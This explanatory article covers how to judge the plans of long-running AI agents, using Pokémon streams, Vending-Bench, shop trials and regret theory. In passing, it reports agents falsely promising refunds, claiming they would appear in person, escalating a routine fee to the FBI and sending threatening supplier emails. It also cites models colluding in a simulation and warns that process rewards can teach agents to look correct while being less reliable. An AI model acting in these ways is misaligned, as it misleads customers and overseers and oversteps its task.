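# Sensible steps, poor plan: judging the strategy of long AI agent runs

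## What it means for the steps to be sensible and the plan poor

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions in an environment. A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs tests in a terminal, and a research agent searches the web and opens pages. People who build or supervise agents usually judge them by the end result or by each action separately. Both methods can miss a fault that occurs in long runs, where the agent handles each action competently but its overall approach is wrong. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that agents competent at sub-skills do not reliably succeed at the whole task.

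### Basic terms

The model always works with surrounding software, called the harness or scaffold, that runs the tools and feeds the results back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

A *step* is one turn of the agent, consisting of its reasoning, one action and what the environment returns. If the agent writes that it should look at the error first, runs the test and gets an error message back, that is one step. A *trajectory*, or run, is the whole sequence of steps on one task, from instruction to stop. In the notation of *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), the agent chooses action $a_t$ from the history $h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$, where $x$ is the task and each $o$ is what the environment returned.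 Every action therefore depends on everything before it, so one early wrong idea can affect forty later steps.

A *plan*, or strategy, is the approach that organises the steps. Some agents write their plan down as a list, while others show it only through what they do. For example, twenty edits in a row to the same file amount to a plan to fix that file. Unwritten plans are harder to judge. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built separate automatic judges for the quality of a plan and for how closely the agent followed it, but had to leave both out when evaluating a coding agent whose record contained no written plan.

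An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the agent has completed the task by the end. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent succeeds if a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent says in its closing message. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers and observed that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks need more steps, and that researchers respond by producing signals for individual steps.

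*Step-level feedback* gives each step its own score or label. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people marked a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. *Trajectory-level feedback* gives one score or comparison to a whole run, for example that run B found the fault with a third of the effort of run A.

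A *process reward model* is a model trained or prompted to score intermediate steps. In the version given by the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it takes the task and the steps so far and returns the probability that the latest step is correct. Developers use such models to train agents and to choose among candidate runs. To score a whole run, they typically add up or average the step scores, as *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes. The result holds no information beyond the step scores, so forty steps scored at 0.8 average 0.8 whatever the run achieved.

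### A failing test and forty reasonable steps

In an invented example, a software project exports reports that contain dates. One of its tests writes a report with the project's export module, reads it back with a third-party date library and compares the times. The test fails because the returned time has lost its time zone. Someone asks an agent to fix this and allows it 40 steps.

The fault lies in a wrong dependency version. The project's requirements file asks for version 3 of the date library. The machine has version 2, which drops the time zone on reading, so nothing the export module writes can make the test pass. One command that lists the installed packages, read next to the requirements file, would have shown the mismatch before the first edit. The agent never runs it. It spends all 40 steps on the export module, and these eight are typical:

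| Step | What the agent does | Why it looks fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the failing test and reads the error | Reproducing the fault comes first in any debugging |
| 2 | Opens the export module | The error concerns a date, and this module writes the dates |
| 3 | Edits the module so that it writes the time zone explicitly | A small edit aimed at the reported symptom |
| 9 | Opens the exported file, finds the time zone there and concludes that the notation must be wrong | Libraries do differ in the notations they accept |
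| 10 | Changes the notation from "+02:00" to "+0200" | A quick way to test the idea from step 9 |
| 18 | Adds a line that prints each date just before the module writes it | The standard way to find where a value goes wrong |
| 27 | Moves the date formatting into a helper function | The code is tidier and easier to test |
| 40 | Stops, and reports that the export code is cleaner but the test still fails | An honest account of the result |

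### Three meanings of "sensible"

A step is *plausible on its own* if a reader who sees only that step finds nothing wrong with it. All eight steps in the table pass this weak test, which may be the only one an automatic scorer ends up applying. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a process reward model rewards steps for looking plausible, the agent in training may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

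A step can be *right for the plan*, meaning it is the best move under the plan the agent has already adopted. Once the agent has decided that the export module is at fault, trying another notation at step 10 is a good idea, and the extra printing at step 18 is what a careful engineer would do next. Judging steps this way takes the diagnosis as given. Jia and colleagues similarly separate plan adherence from plan quality because an agent can strictly follow a plan that does not solve the user's request.

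Or a step can be *right for the task*: the best move given everything the agent could know at that point. That covers what the agent has already seen, and also the checks open to it and what they cost. Steps 1 and 2 pass. Step 3 is doubtful even for someone who does not know how the story ends. Suppose that only one such failure in twenty comes from a wrong version. Missing it can cost nearly 40 steps, so on average the check saves almost two steps and costs one, before anyone counts the value of the finished task. At step 9 the case becomes much stronger. The time zone is there in the file, so the export module has done its job and suspicion should move to whatever reads the file. From then on the agent's moves are plausible on their own and right for the plan, and as long as the version check remains undone they are wrong for the task. (The *regret* of a step puts a number on this kind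 of failure: it is how much the best achievable result falls because the agent took this action instead of the best one.)

Real runs show a similar pattern. *Update from Hell* (2026) examined 1,262 failed attempts by coding agents to upgrade software dependencies. In 361 of them the agent had misidentified the cause, for instance by treating a removed programming interface as a network problem. A case in *SWE-Next* (2026) is even closer to the invented example. The agent edited a file called pex.py and reran the tests, but the target test kept failing on a missing module because of an unresolved problem with the interpreter or environment. The mistake can also be smaller. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) looked at 12 bugs with simple fixes that no agent had solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in 10 cases they failed through poor architectural judgement, typically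 by patching the place where the symptom appeared.

Failed runs can contain many correct steps. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 encountered tool errors at similar rates in failed and successful runs. Fan and colleagues' annotators marked between 25.5% and 64.3% of the steps in failed runs as correct, depending on the type of task. Their rule was strict: every step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake. Without that rule, the shares would presumably be higher. Failed runs did contain more incorrect steps than successful ones, so step labels provide some information about the result.

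### Wasteful, myopic and doomed plans

A *wasteful* plan succeeds but involves needless work. Suppose the agent in the example finally lists the installed packages at step 38, installs version 3 at step 39 and sees the test pass at step 40. It receives the same outcome reward as a run that did this in five steps. To help distinguish such runs, the annotation guide in *CodeTracer* (2026) has annotators mark redundant steps in successful runs, such as rereading a file, and attempts that the agent later reverted or replaced. A reverted attempt is not always wasteful, though. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of successful runs on a benchmark of terminal tasks had recovered from at least one error. The extra work is needless only if a shorter route was open to the agent at the time.

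A plan is *myopic* if it takes an early gain that prevents a better result. Suppose five tests fail instead of one, and the agent strips the time zones from every date in the project. Three tests immediately pass, but the other two compare times in different countries and now cannot pass unless the agent undoes the change.

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such situations deliberately. Their agents answered questions by moving from fact to fact through a database, and the researchers planted "myopic traps", moves that scored best at that step but led to a poor region of the database. Agents that picked the best-scoring move each time took the trap at the first decision in 55.6% of cases. The rate rose to 71.9% when agents kept several high-scoring paths open, and fell to 23.6% when they simulated a few moves ahead. The methods performed equally well when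 the researchers forced the correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the trap. The default model was small (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters), so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The forced-move results are better evidence, because one early choice decided the result under every method.

A *doomed* plan, such as patching the export module, cannot succeed however well the agent carries it out. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word differently, calling a *task* doomed if a given agent succeeds at it no more than one time in eight. That describes the agent and the task together, whereas a doomed plan can occur even on an easy task, such as fixing the failing test. Before calling a plan doomed, a judge should therefore check that some other plan would have worked. Anthropic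 advises that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken. A run with a doomed plan may still succeed if the agent drops the plan before *lock-in*, the point in a failed run after which observers find no correct recovery.

### Bad luck, bad execution and what the agent could have known

A run can also fail under a good plan. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason sorts human errors by whether the actions went as the person intended. An error is a slip or a lapse if the actions did not go as intended. If they went as intended but missed the goal, the error is probably a mistake, a fault in the plan itself. An agent that finds the version mismatch at step 3 but mistypes the number and installs version 1 has carried out a good plan badly. The plan is also good if the agent types the right number but the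 run fails through bad luck, because the package server is down until the budget runs out.

A poor plan can also succeed by luck. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason describes a sliced golf ball that bounces off a tree and onto the green, and says this could hardly count as correct performance. Similarly, if an automatic update installed version 3 while the agent was working on its helper function, the test would pass, but the plan would be no better.

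Zhao and colleagues had annotators identify the decisive error and its cause in each of 1,184 failed runs. In 8.8% the agent had chosen a reasonable strategy but failed to execute it, and in another 8.8% something in the environment blocked it. In 57.9% the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information that would have prevented the error. Most of the rest came from missing knowledge. The 57.9% covers more than poor planning, since a run can be counted there because the agent misread one line of output. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may fail in different proportions.

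We can't tell these causes apart from a single result. When Shen and colleagues ran one agent eight times on each of 150 coding tasks, it solved 77 tasks every time, 28 never, and 45 only some of the time. In some of the successful attempts at those 45, the agent may have chosen a different plan, and in others the same plan may have gone better.

People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its result, even when they know all the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients and otherwise relieves pain and lengthens life. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched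 cases, success added 0.70 to the rating.

Baron and Hershey hold that information that arrives after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality, because the person deciding could not have used it. The same reasoning applies to agents. Training feedback based on the result of each run will sometimes reward a lucky guess and penalise a sound check that happened to find nothing. Baron and Hershey do accept a bad outcome as fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew. This exception matters less for agents, because the trajectory records nearly everything the agent saw.

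Judging an agent by what it could have known is stricter than judging it by what it knew. The agent in the example did not know the library's version, but the requirements file was in the project and the check took one command, so it should have known. If it had run the check and the machine had wrongly reported version 3, turning to the export module would have been a sound choice that failed through bad luck. That would have been true at least until step 9, when the time zone in the exported file gave the agent a reason to look again.

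## Recognising the pattern: long runs that got stuck despite competent moves

The best-documented cases of sensible steps under a poor plan come from agents playing video games and running small shops. Viewers watched the games live for months, and researchers published parts of the shops' records. In most of these runs, the agent needed something it had already passed or a fact it could have learned with one more action.

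### Four days around a gym

ClaudePlaysPokemon is a public stream in which Anthropic's Claude models play Pokémon Red, a children's game about exploring towns and caves, collecting items and winning eight badges. Its developer, David Hershey, says in Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* that he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. A simple harness sends the model screenshots and lets it press buttons and keep written notes in place of a long-term memory.

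*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025), an account by a regular viewer, describes how the model tried to enter a gym whose entrance lies behind a small tree that the player must cut down. It spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling the top of the building looking for a way through. It had the right idea that cutting was involved, so it also tried to cut through the roof. Each move is easy to defend, because buildings are normally reached by an open path and cutting was in fact required. But the agent was looking for a gap when it needed to remove an obstacle. Once, while looking for an open path, it walked past the tree in full view, then noticed it minutes later on the way back, after it had given up on finding a path. The episode ended when Claude left to complete another part of the game. It returned over 13,000 steps later and found the right tree almost immediately.

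Claude spent about 9,000 of those 13,000 steps on a single obstacle in the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze with floor tiles that carry the player along. The goal was to the right, but the only route to it began on the left. Claude stood at the crucial spot dozens of times but seemed to notice the tiles on its left fewer than five times.

The next obstacle, a large office building called Silph Co., took even longer. The player needs a key card that lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way area, but according to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), Opus 4.5 had become convinced that items on the ground were worthless. It searched the building repeatedly for just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. Searching floor by floor was sensible, but Claude had ruled out the kind of item it needed to find. When the key came into view, Claude often dismissed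 it as an irrelevant character. It eventually picked the key up, for no reason that viewers could see. A later building, the Pokémon Mansion, took 112,000 steps, because Claude could not work out which switch moved which barrier and kept writing its mistakes into its notes.

*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* reports that viewers regularly called the run doomed and asked the developer to step in, only for Claude to stumble on the solution. It concludes that persistence does wonders. That is fair for a stream with no fixed limit on steps, where even a very wasteful plan can succeed. An agent limited to 10,000 steps would have failed in Silph Co., even though a judge reading its record would have found a tidy, methodical search.

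### The guard and the tea

Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built a more elaborate harness for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played the sister game Pokémon Blue. According to the project's page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), the model received data from the game's memory and a map that filled in as it explored. It could also call on two copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. Another copy reviewed the play every 25 turns.

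In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake the guard wants tea, an item that does not exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini several times came to believe that it needed the tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The search made sense given that belief, but nothing in the game could confirm the belief and no amount of searching would refute it.

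The harness helped such beliefs persist. Roughly every 100 actions, a summary replaced the recent messages. If a false statement got into the summary or the list of goals, the model worked from it without the observations that might have contradicted it. Google's report calls this "context poisoning" and notes that it can take a very long time to undo. The reviewing copy of Gemini also caused some fixations. *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red*, a first-hand account of similar tests, describes the same weakness in a second model called in to give hints. That model was sometimes very helpful in breaking loops, but it occasionally picked up a hallucination from the main conversation and treated it as true. For Gemini's second run, the developer instructed the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it remembered. Several false beliefs from other games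 did not return, although the instruction may also have kept the model from using some useful knowledge.

Google's report also describes "topological traps", puzzles in which the goal looks close but the route to it begins with a detour. Gemini struggled with one in the Team Rocket Hideout, as Claude did. Yet the route-planning helper, running on the same Gemini model, solved that maze on its first attempt when it had to produce the whole path at once. So the model could find the route, but it got lost when it chose one move at a time and the move that seemed to bring it closest to the goal was wrong.

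### Which of these failures have newer models left behind?

Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. It had to push boulders onto switches in the floor. A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says the model often noticed an odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration, although most viewers thought it could not see the switches. At one point it apparently wrote down what a switch looks like, which helped with the next puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files.

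Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches, and it dropped failing approaches sooner than Opus 4.5 had. According to the same discussion, this led to a new kind of waste. The model tended to leave a cave as soon as it met difficulty, even when everything it needed was inside, so it travelled back and forth between puzzles it could solve one by one. It also went to get the ability to light up a dark tunnel, although the harness already marked the walkable tiles.

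It is hard to say how much of the success was due to the model, because the harness had also changed and nobody seems to have run the older models in the new one. Hershey had added a zoom tool and a store for screenshots, and had let the model press more buttons per step, but he had removed a critic model that earlier versions relied on. There was some luck too, because Opus 4.7 threw away an item that teaches a way of escaping from caves. Previous Claudes had escaped this way in frustration, which reset their puzzles.

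Other comparisons better isolate the model's effect. Google ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller 2.5 Flash in the same harness, and Flash often failed to find even simple paths. Zhang later raced Gemini 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro in the longer game Pokémon Crystal. When 3 Pro had won, 2.5 Pro had four of the sixteen badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory*. *AI Agent Showdown* (2025) adds that 2.5 Pro got caught in loops in a lighthouse, and that 3 Pro needed half as many turns. Tools matter as well. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a map that fills in with exploration, plus a prompt to explore everything first, gets around many weaknesses in vision and spatial reasoning.

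The latest result comes from an update in the discussion thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*. Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, in just over 50 hours using only the screen image. Opus 4.7 had needed 325 hours for Red, and an average person takes about 30 for FireRed. A 50-hour run is too short to contain a loop of several weeks. Viewers could not check for shorter loops because only edited videos were released, and some suspect that the training data included records of earlier runs.

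### A delivery that had not arrived

The same pattern appears in a task with no maze or pixelated graphics. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could keep doing simple things for a long time by having them run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders goods by email and instructs a sub-agent to stock the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages.

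Runs usually derailed in the same way:

1. The agent places an order and receives a confirmation with an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date it assumes that the goods are there and tells the sub-agent to stock the machine.
3. The goods arrive later in the day, so the sub-agent reports an error.
4. The agent looks for the cause of the error somewhere else, and keeps looking.

Waiting for the arrival email or checking the inventory again in the evening would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When the daily $2 fee kept coming, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. It still had $476. In another run, the same model blamed poor sales on the location and started researching permits for a new site. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked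 its inventory once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

The later emails are absurd, but the early ones are what a competent shopkeeper would send to a supplier who had failed to deliver. Someone who read only the early emails would not see the fault unless they knew about the single inventory check.

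A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it reread an old arrival email and noticed from the date that the goods had come after it tried to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models failed because they ran out of memory. Across nine models, the average day on which sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.167) with the average day on which the memory filled up. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. A correlation based on nine averages is weak evidence, but several models stopped selling weeks after their memory had filled, which makes a full memory an unlikely trigger. The environment may have contributed to the first mistake, since a confirmation that included the hour might have prevented it,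 but it did not make the agents hold on to the wrong explanation.

None of this showed in the average scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, well above the $844 of the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). An agent that closed its business in the third week could not end the year with such sums, so the early collapses must at least have become rare among the best models. But progress has not been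 steady. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, found Claude Opus 4.8 much worse than Opus 4.7 (*Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026).

The models also earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. The balances don't show whether the shortfall comes from unproductive loops, poor prices or an unambitious plan.

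### Shops with real customers

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in a San Francisco office as part of Project Vend. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed stock, prices and orders over several weeks. It lost money at first, partly because of discounts, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. According to TechRadar, it also promised refunds that it never processed, and once claimed that it would turn up to see customers itself, dressed in a blazer and tie.

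A similar trial at a newspaper's offices used two agents, one to run the kiosk and one to act as chief executive. Futurism reports that the trial began with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

A discount pleases a customer today, and an odd purchase may turn out to be popular. The fault appears only when someone adds up the concessions and compares them with the shop's earnings, so this is a myopic plan in the sense used earlier, not a loop. Putting a second agent in charge did not prevent it. The stronger results of 2026 come from simulations, so they don't show how newer models would cope with real customers who bargain.

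### In-context locking

Single cases can't show how common the pattern is. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in three artificial worlds whose rules the agent had to discover by experiment. In one, the agent walks over a grid of letters and works out how each letter changes its score or energy. In another, it crosses alien organisms to learn how they inherit traits. In the third, it enters strings of letters and infers the rules that transform them. The best model averaged 14.33 points out of 100. The 33 human participants averaged 26.52, so people found the tasks hard too.

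Luo and colleagues concluded from reading the trajectories that failures had two root causes. One was a lack of ability, for example in logic or planning. The other was what they called *in-context locking*, in which the agent settles on an early pattern, assumption or habit and has no mechanism for questioning it. They list eight types of error (nine, by the count in the paper's introduction). They trace repetitive looping to locking alone, while settling on a conclusion too early, misusing tools and repeating the same error can come from either cause. They attribute the other four to lack of ability: incoherent plans, memory faults, experiments that change several things at once, and a wrong picture of how the environment works.

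In one run in the genetics world, DeepSeek-V3 got stuck in a loop. From message 28 onwards, it repeatedly crossed a blue organism with a white one, wrote a note and inspected the offspring. This went on for dozens of steps, with nearly identical notes. Each round had a stated purpose, a result and a sensible-sounding next step, so anyone who read only one round would take it for careful laboratory work.

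To support this statistically, Luo and colleagues measured how uncertain the model GLM-4.5 was about each next word, and found that its uncertainty fell as the runs went on. This is consistent with locking, but uncertainty would also fall if the agent were learning the rules or merely repeating the format of its own notes, so the case readings are better evidence.

Another of their experiments varied the number of hidden rules in the grid world from one to five, and GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% to 5.6%. They take this as a sign that the length of the task is the main obstacle. But the score is the percentage of hidden rules found, so it can fall just because there are more rules to find. The average number the agent found hardly fell, from about 0.34 with one hidden rule to about 0.28 with two, three, four or five. It almost doubled its tool calls, from about 46 to 88, without finding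 more rules.

Allowing more steps did not reliably help either. In the grid world, GLM-4.5 did best with 125 steps and slightly worse with 150. In the genetics world, it did best with 25 steps, the fewest it was given. It made better use of long runs when the researchers cleared its history as the context filled up and had it reread its own notes. This depends on the notes being right, because with notes like those in the hunt for the tea, the model would start again from the same false belief.

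### How failures change with task length

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark of more everyday work with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected over 3,100 trajectories from models in the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Finding and buying headphones under $200, for example, has a length of eight, however many actions the agent takes. This distinction is useful when reading a long record, which may show an agent failing at a short task after 50 attempts.

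The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. Some decline is expected from arithmetic alone, since an agent that completes each of four independent tasks 80% of the time will complete all four only 41% of the time. But measured success rates mostly stayed steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on tasks involving websites and robots, and later on those involving operating systems and databases.

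Wang, Bai and colleagues had a language model sort failed runs into seven categories by cause. Four categories, covering 72.5% of failures, concern what happens during the run: trouble with the environment, misread instructions, planning errors, and early mistakes that later steps build on. The other three, covering 27.5%, are false assumptions, lost information, and instructions that the agent ignores although they are still in its context. One of their database examples is very close to sensible steps under a poor plan. An early query fails to exclude deleted records, and every later analysis uses its result, so all the totals are too high even if each later query is flawless.

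Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. However, their main breakdown sorts failures by type of work, so it is better evidence that these failures are common than that longer tasks cause them. The labels were also checked on a small sample of 40 failed runs, where agreement was 0.61 between two experts and 0.84 between the model and one human (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

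### Signs to look for in a new run

Each of the following signs is a reason to stop reading step by step and look at the whole run, though none of them proves that the plan is bad.

- The agent keeps returning to the same state, such as the same room, file or error message, and has learned nothing in between. Repeated commands in a log are easy to count. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed calls as their conversations grew longer. Going back is fine if the agent brings something new, as Opus 4.5 did when it returned to the gym.
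- The repairs vary while the supposed cause stays the same. Haiku changed its deadlines and never rechecked its inventory, and the agent with the failing date test kept reworking the export module. It helps to ask which cheap check could prove the supposed cause wrong, and whether the agent has run it.
- The notes or summaries repeat a claim that no observation supports. A reader can trace the claim back to where it first appears. For the tea, there was nothing in the game to find.
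- Effort grows without a new result. Ruling out a possibility counts as a result, so a long search may be going well even if the agent has found nothing yet. Fifty near-identical experiments rule out no more than the first few did.

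## Why scores for single steps miss a bad plan

In theory, a judge that scored every step perfectly could tell exactly how much a run lost and at which steps, even though the signs of a stuck run appear only over many steps. Real judges fall short because a perfect score depends on what would have happened after every other action the agent could have taken.

### Value and regret

In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, a *state* $s$ contains everything that bears on what can happen next. For a language agent, the simplest choice of state is the whole history so far. With this choice, we compare the agent only with plans that use what it has seen or could still find out.

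The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the best result that any way of continuing could achieve from there, averaged over chance. The value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the average result if the agent takes action $a$ now and continues in the best possible way afterwards. The regret of the step is the difference:

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

Regret is never negative, since no action can beat the best one, and it is zero when the agent could not have done better.

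In the example of the failing date test, suppose that a passing test scores 1, each step subtracts 0.01 and the agent may stop at any time. By step 10 the agent has seen the time zone in the exported file. For simplicity, suppose this proves that the date library is at fault. The agent could then finish in three steps by listing the packages, installing version 3 and rerunning the test, so $V^*$ is 0.97. If it changes the notation instead, it wastes one step but can still make the repair, so $Q^*$ is 0.96 and the regret is 0.01.

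The same holds for every needless edit up to step 37. At step 38, exactly three steps remain. One more edit leaves too few steps for the repair, so $Q^*$ drops to −0.01 and the regret jumps to 0.98. A reader who compared steps 37 and 38 would see two similar edits to the same file and could not tell from the code or the reasoning that only the second rules out the repair, because the difference is the number of steps left.

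### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lemma that connects single steps to whole runs. It compares any two policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. If one of them is the best possible policy and the task ends after a limited number of steps, the lemma becomes:

$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

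The left side is the expected loss, the gap between the best achievable result from the start and the average result of the agent's policy $\pi$. The right side is the average total regret of the steps the agent takes. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, the lemma was already implicit in several earlier analyses.

The proof works by cancellation. On average, the value of an action equals the reward $r_t$ it brings plus the value of the state it leads to, so the average regret of step $t$ is $V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})$. In the sum of these terms, each state's value after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves the value of the starting state minus the total reward.

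For the date test, the regrets for single steps add up to the total loss. From step 10 on, the agent could have reached 0.97, but it took 31 more steps without passing the test and ended at −0.31, a loss of 1.28. The regrets are 0.01 for each of 28 edits, 0.98 for step 38 and 0.01 for each of the last two steps, which also total 1.28.

When chance is involved, a single run's shortfall also includes luck, the difference between an action's expected and actual results. Luck averages to zero over many runs, and regret excludes it. If the package server goes down just as the agent tries to install version 3, the run fails but the agent's regret does not rise. So a judge who knew the regret of every action could tell a bad plan from bad luck.

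Perfect step scores would also be enough for training. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the average result of some reference policy from the same state. If the reference policy is the best possible one, the advantage is regret with a minus sign. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantages under any reference policy can serve as an ideal step reward. The expected sum of the advantages over a run differs from the expected result only by a constant, so the policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

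They also proved that using the action values $Q$ themselves as rewards can lead to a worse policy. The date test suggests why. Each needless edit from step 10 to step 37 has a $Q^*$ of 0.96, because success is still within reach, and the values of these 28 edits add up to nearly 27. The direct repair takes three steps, and their values total only 2.94. A trainer who adds up each step's estimated chance of eventual success therefore rewards the agent for staying close to success without reaching it.

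### Three ways to lose a run

These results require accurate values, but real judges usually have something much coarser, such as a good/bad label or the +1, 0 and −1 scores of Fan and colleagues. Three invented runs show what these coarser scores can miss.

In one run, an agent takes 75 steps to do a job that needs 15. Each of the 60 needless steps loses 0.01, for a total of 0.6. A judge who marks a step as bad only when it loses at least 0.05 passes them all. A finer scale helps only if the judge can use it accurately. Suppose the judge estimates each step's loss with a typical error of 0.1, independently from step to step. The errors partly cancel, but the typical error of the sum is still $0.1 \times \sqrt{60}$, or about 0.77, which is more than the total loss. If the judge makes the same mistake each time, for instance by treating every reread file as diligence, the errors don't cancel.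 Comparing the run's length with that of a 15-step run would reveal the waste immediately.

In another run, a research agent has to find out whether a law passed in 2019 changed rents in a city, and it can afford one dataset. At step 4 it buys the larger and cheaper of two, from a well-known provider, but the data begin in 2020. This purchase lowers the best achievable result from 0.9 to 0.3, though the other 59 steps are faultless. This run also loses 0.6 over 60 steps, but the judge has only one chance to notice. A judge who marks step 4 as bad still reports that 98% of the steps were good. To score the purchase correctly, the judge has to work through part of the plan in advance, realising that the comparison needs figures from before 2019 and then checking when the data start.

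Now suppose a partial answer is worth nothing, so the same purchase reduces the best achievable result to zero. For the next 56 steps, the agent cleans the data, checks outliers and fits careful models. Each step's regret is just its cost of 0.01, because the only better option left is to stop. Even a perfect scorer would find almost nothing wrong with these steps. Fan and colleagues' rule labels them all wrong because they build on an uncorrected mistake. This makes it much easier to see that the run is failing, but training on those labels would discourage the agent from cleaning data, which it should do again next time.

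A trainer can instead collect only whole-run results and work out the step rewards from them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that, under certain conditions, learning this way is not fundamentally harder than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor that grows with the length of the run. Their bound on the error grows with the length to the power of 1.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If runs were ten times as long, a trainer would need a thousand times as many to keep the same guarantee. This bound is for the worst case, so far fewer runs may be enough in practice.

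The conditions are harder to meet for language agents. The recorded runs must cover the states the improved agent will reach and the actions it will take, and different runs must pass through the same states so that a trainer can compare them. If the state is the whole history, two runs that differ at step 2 never share a state again. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that for a language model writing word by word, covering states and actions means covering entire runs.

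### Three propositions about greedy choice

Wang and colleagues, who used planted traps to show how one early choice can decide a run, also analyze the problem theoretically in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They model step-by-step reasoning as a *greedy* policy. In each state, the agent gives every available action a local score $\hat{u}(s,a)$, such as how plausible it looks, and takes the action with the highest score. The score need not reflect anything that happens later.

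Their first proposition concerns any such score that ranks one action above another in some state. For any run of at least two steps and any amount $M$, they can construct an environment in which the greedy agent earns nothing and the best plan earns at least $M$. The construction is very small. With $M = 100$ and invented actions, it looks like this:

| First move | Local score | Reward at once | Reward from the only next move |
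|---|---|---|---|
| Open the top search result | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Request the archived file | 0.6 | 0 | 100 |

The greedy agent opens the search result and ends with nothing. That move has a regret of 100, although it scored higher than the other move.

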